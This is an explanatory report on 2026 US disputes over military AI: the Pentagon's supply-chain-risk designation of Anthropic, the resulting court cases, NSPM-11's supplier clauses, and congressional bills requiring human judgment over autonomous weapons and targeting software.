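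On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth publicly instructed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because it might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

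Anthropic's contract term on autonomous weapons was stricter than the Directive. The Directive allowed three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon with Claude inside it, but the contract would have required Anthropic's agreement as well. It is unclear exactly which systems the term covered, since "lethal autonomous warfare" is not one of the Directive's categories. Just Security argued that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a contract that relies on such a phrase has the same problem. If an officer let software send the location of every likely rocket launcher straight to a missile battery, Anthropic might call that autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon might call it a target list used with ordinary missiles.

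### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had labeled it a risk under two separate statutes.

One case is in a federal district court in California, where on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The government appealed, and in August Lin ruled against it again. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quoted Lin's finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government. Lin also found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The August ruling was still in effect in late September.

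The other case, in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and some employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

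On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that the military might not be able to depend on Claude, given the limits built into the model and the open dispute over its contract. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

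On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

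The two cases can change how much a supplier risks by refusing a contract term. A supplier that risks losing only one contract can refuse more easily than one that might also lose its business with every other defense contractor. But neither case will decide whether Claude may guide an autonomous weapon. Even if Anthropic wins both, the Pentagon can still refuse to buy a model that comes with limits, and a loss in both would leave the rules for autonomous weapons as they are.

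### What NSPM-11 added about suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after the designation, and two of its clauses seem to respond to the dispute. The first requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. It also requires them to ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

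The part about changes has a good safety argument behind it. If a supplier updates a target-recognition program after testers have measured how often it mistakes farm trucks for launchers, the measured error rate may no longer be right, and officers would be relying on it without knowing that.

The part about blocking is more contentious. It clearly rules out a remote switch that would let a company turn off a model in the middle of a campaign. It is less clear whether it rules out a contract term, which forbids a use but does not physically stop it, or a model trained to refuse certain requests. A refusal does prevent a use, although nobody at the company has to act at the time. NSPM-11 does not contain the words "any lawful use", so a supplier could argue that it may still sell a model with stated limits as long as it keeps no means of shutting the model off. The Pentagon's January policy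 rules this out for its own contracts, but it does not bind the CIA or other agencies.

The second clause directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. The White House did not define such a pattern. A single refusal to accept a contract term probably wouldn't qualify, but a company that insisted on the same limit in every negotiation might be at risk. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

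Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the pillars into contract requirements. If they do, contracts would still shape how the military can use AI, but the government would write the limits that suppliers have to meet.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about accountability for war. Voters choose the president, who appoints the Secretary of Defense, and Congress can question them both, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. In NSPM-11 the White House based public trust in the military on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", and a supplier with a veto over some operations is outside that chain. Supplier limits also pose a practical problem. If five suppliers each had their own definition of autonomous warfare, a commander using systems from all five would have to follow five private rulebooks, and might discover a disagreement only after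 an operation had begun.

Anthropic's side can accept much of this, because it claims only a right to decline to sell its model for certain purposes and to say so openly, not a right to dictate how the Pentagon fights. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else. The *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, pointed out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized the company's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic has also argued that the government's position is contradictory, because the Pentagon called Claude a security risk but required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

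The six-month phase-out is easier to defend than Anthropic suggests, because the military was using Claude in a war and removing it overnight could have been more dangerous than removing it gradually. The argument about punishment is harder to answer. The claim that elected officials should set the rules supports refusing to buy a model with limits, but it does not by itself support stopping other defense contractors from working with the company that sells it.

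Even people who agree with Anthropic's limit have reason to be wary of relying on contracts to restrain the use of force. A company can relax its terms under commercial pressure, and Anthropic had already relaxed some of its own. A company may also be unable to tell how the military uses its model on classified networks. And the Pentagon can turn to a competitor with fewer objections, as it has done. But the case for leaving limits to the government would be more convincing if the government had published its replacement rules. For now, "any lawful use" relies on presidential guidance that has not appeared and on a Directive that is due to change.

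At the May hearing in Washington, the judges also raised a concern that supports both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems, but unpredictability also makes a model a poor choice for a weapon that selects its own targets. The Pentagon's remedy was to look for models without usage limits from other suppliers, and nothing in the judges' remarks suggests that those models are more predictable.

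## Could Congress write the human-judgment rule into law?

Congress could write the rule into law, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would do so. But the bill was still pending in late October, and its wording does not settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Existing statutes only require the Pentagon to report on the Directive, so the Pentagon could drop the human-judgment standard if it told the defense committees within 30 days.

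### What a statute would change

A human-judgment rule in a statute would stay in force under a new administration until Congress changed it. President Trump ended the Framework in NSPM-11, and the Secretary of Defense can rewrite the Directive without Congress's approval, but neither can repeal a statute alone. Repeal takes a vote of both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote of both houses to override a veto.

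A president might still object that such a rule interferes with the commander in chief's power to run a war. Congress could answer that the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces. Congress would have a stronger case for rules on how the Pentagon designs and tests weapons than for instructions about a particular attack.

### What is already law

Congress sets defense policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Together, the acts for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 required the Pentagon to report changes to the Directive, waivers of senior review, and the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

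These duties keep Congress informed but do not restrict what the Pentagon puts in the Directive. If the Pentagon deleted the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the committees could hold hearings or draft a new law, but the weaker text would apply in the meantime. The duties also extend only to what the Directive covers. It does not cover Maven's software, so a change to the way officers use Maven's target lists would not trigger a notice.

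### What the Senate committee proposed

Most of the Senate committee's wording came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the Senate on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the base text of the NDAA, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The main provision is section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as reproduced by Bill Sponsor. Section 1653 adds requirements for human oversight of the use of force.

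Section 1647 would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, so the committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. The Coons-Reed bill paired maximizing those uses with "continuous and rigorous human oversight", which the committee softened to "appropriate human oversight".

The committee also adopted an amendment from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that would require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Kelly's separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines this as the ability to exercise "informed human agency". Under this definition, a person must be able to understand the situation the weapon is operating in, supervise or stop the weapon, and make sure its use is lawful.

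For the Army's loitering munition, the committee's text would require that a crew be able to watch it in flight, call it off, and take manual control if an enemy jammed it. The munition would also have to record how it selected targets, so that investigators could find out why if it attacked a farm truck. Operators would be tested regularly on identifying targets themselves, which would help if the software failed. They could also report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal, much as the Framework required for high-impact AI.

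The bill would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That ban is narrower than the Framework's rule, which also covered steps critical to informing the president's decision. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and the president ordered a launch in response, a person would still have made the decision. The Arms Control Association noted that the committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

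Several of the Directive's testing rules would become law. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic trials of weapons, would have to ensure that systems work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the director might have far fewer people to carry out a larger legal duty.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Kelly's bill models its record on aviation safety reporting and would include cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it. If an analyst removed a school from a target list, for example, the Pentagon could learn from the software's mistake without anyone having died.

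### Does the drafting work?

The bill leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. Section 1647 does sort weapons into two "levels", but it does so by risk. A weapon is at Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The loitering munition would clearly be at Level 2, but that classification does not determine how carefully an Army commander must study the area before launching it. NOTUS similarly reported that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like.

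Kelly's design rules are more concrete, but they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several only "when appropriate given system design". If the Army designed a munition without a radio link, it could argue that a way to call it off was not appropriate for that design. But another part of section 1647 requires operators to keep a means of deactivating any system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior", with no such qualification, so the section seems to both allow and forbid this munition.

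For this reason, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) probably goes too far in saying that the amendment would effectively override the changes Trump ordered. The amendment would stop the Pentagon from abandoning human responsibility altogether, but the Pentagon could still loosen much of the Directive and argue that it was complying.

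The bill would also change senior review, although the Arms Control Association describes it as codifying the existing process. The Directive requires three officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Section 1647 requires verification by only one person, either the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering or someone else the Secretary picks. That person must consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but the Under Secretary for Policy has no required role. The Pentagon could keep all three approvals, but the statute would not require it to. The new review is stricter in one respect, because it would come before prototyping, which the Directive's review does not cover.

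News reports differ on whether the Coons-Reed bill would restrict the use of AI to plan attacks. NOTUS reported that it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described a ban on applying lethal force without such judgment. The bill's text supports Bloomberg Law's description, since the ban concerns "the employment of lethal force by autonomous weapon systems". As worded, it would not stop an officer from approving a list of 50 AI-recommended targets for ordinary missiles.

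Section 1647 would also cover planning, because reviewers would have to confirm that a system lets commanders, operators and analysts exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force in its "planning and employment processes". This test would apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. On an ordinary reading, that includes software that ranks targets, which would close the largest gap in the Directive.

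But the Coons-Reed bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Almost the same words keep targeting software outside the Directive, so if the final law includes this exception, the Pentagon could argue that Maven is exempt. Without the exception, the rule would be far too broad, because the bill does not define "artificial intelligence capability". A program that summarizes personnel records might need a review of whether it "completes engagements" within the right area. Congress could avoid both problems by naming the software it means to cover, such as programs that nominate or rank targets or estimate civilian harm.

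The other exceptions in the Coons-Reed bill have similar problems. Under the Directive, a weapon that defends a drone by attacking equipment is exempt only from senior review. The bill would also exempt it from the statutory design and testing rules, so the main remaining limit would be the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

The bill also has an exception for weapons that no human continuously monitors, if the Secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. This makes sense for a ship's missile defense. However, any one of the congressional defense committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that one house of Congress cannot veto an executive decision by itself, so a court would probably strike down a veto by a single committee.

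Even a well-drafted version would leave gaps. Section 1647 gives its instructions to the Secretary of Defense, so it would not cover an armed CIA drone. The Coons-Reed bill does not give victims a right to sue. Congress would have to enforce the law mainly through hearings, funding and the annual report that the bill requires until 2037.

### The House version and the rival bills

By contrast, section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA would clearly cover targeting software but let the Pentagon write most of the rules.

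Other members of Congress have proposed their own wording. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, published the *HALO Act Text* (2026), and Gillibrand published the *SAM AI Bill* (2026). In mid-July a group of House members, including Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Tom Barrett, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*.

| Bill | Wording that could cover targeting software | Possible gap |
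|---|---|---|
| Schiff | Weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" | Software on a headquarters screen may not be part of a weapon system |
| Gillibrand | High-consequence uses, including "intelligence support to lethal targeting" | The definition refers to uses that the Secretary designates |
| Beyer and Barrett | Targets generated by AI, which commanders must verify with a non-AI source | This duty ends after five years |

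The bill from Beyer and Barrett would do the most to change what a commander does before a strike, but its required check against a non-AI source helps only if that source is right. A commander who checked an AI recommendation against the outdated database reportedly behind the Minab strike could have met the requirement and still hit the school. The bill would need to require a recent source that is independent of the recommendation, whether or not that source uses AI.

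According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the same bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of these weapons, except for missile defense. Because of the "or", a person would not have to approve each attack, and having someone watch an autonomous weapon might be enough.

### How far the bills have got

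The House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House also attached the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an unrelated elections bill, so the two chambers have another dispute to settle.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill 18 to 9 on 10 June. Kelly voted against it despite the amendment, citing the $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency about the Iran war. On 14 July, a motion to move toward debate on the bill got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Legis1 reported that Democrats had refused to treat the bill as routine while Trump continued the war without authorization from Congress. The Senate had taken no further steps by 1 September, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to put guardrails in the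 bill.

A late NDAA is not unusual, since Congress has enacted it an average of 45 days after the start of the fiscal year since fiscal 1977. Both chambers would have to approve the same text, so the human-judgment provisions could still change or disappear in negotiations. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both versions as largely reflecting lawmakers' efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. That shared aim gives the provisions some chance of surviving, even though the chambers worded them differently.

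### Should the rule be in a statute?

Supporters of a statute mostly argue that the decision is too serious to leave to the Pentagon. Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate provisions, told NOTUS that current law was not keeping up and that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that taking people out of lethal decisions would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. He had written to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering for the new Directive, but had received no reply.

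Gallego's unanswered letter is a practical argument for legislation, because a senator who must ask the department what it plans to change has little influence over the result. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* likewise argues that the NDAA should protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations as it develops AI for military use.

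Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, which is the main difficulty with putting rules in a statute. He said lawmakers also had to consider what adversaries were developing. If Congress required a particular test and engineers then found a better one, the Pentagon might have to run both until Congress amended the law.

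Congress could fix such problems in the following year's NDAA, but a dispute over something else could delay the bill. The Senate blocked debate on the 2027 NDAA because of the Iran war, not because of anything the bill would do about autonomous weapons. A similar delay could keep an obsolete testing rule in force for months.

A statute could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the principle and leaving the technical details to the Pentagon. The Coons-Reed bill does nearly the opposite. It leaves the central phrase almost as open as the Directive does, but lists 12 testing requirements, one of which refers to changes in a "state transition matrix", a table of how a system moves between operating modes.

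Writing the phrase into law without defining it could make the standard harder to tighten. Officials could no longer delete the phrase, but they could defend a loose reading by pointing out that Congress had chosen a flexible standard. A vague statute would still be better than none if the Directive would otherwise lose the phrase.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 Directive, is less worried about the Pentagon's revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions on force. These views are consistent because the military's interest in reliability gives it a reason to test whether a munition hits the launcher it recognizes, but not necessarily to keep a person responsible for deciding whether to attack.

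Congress could write that principle more precisely without choosing a technology. It could require a named officer to authorize each use of force, know the measured error rate of any software involved, and have a recent, independent source for checking fixed targets. The Pentagon would decide how to measure errors and which sources to use. Rounds's objection is much weaker against a rule like this, because the officer's duties would stay the same when the software changed.
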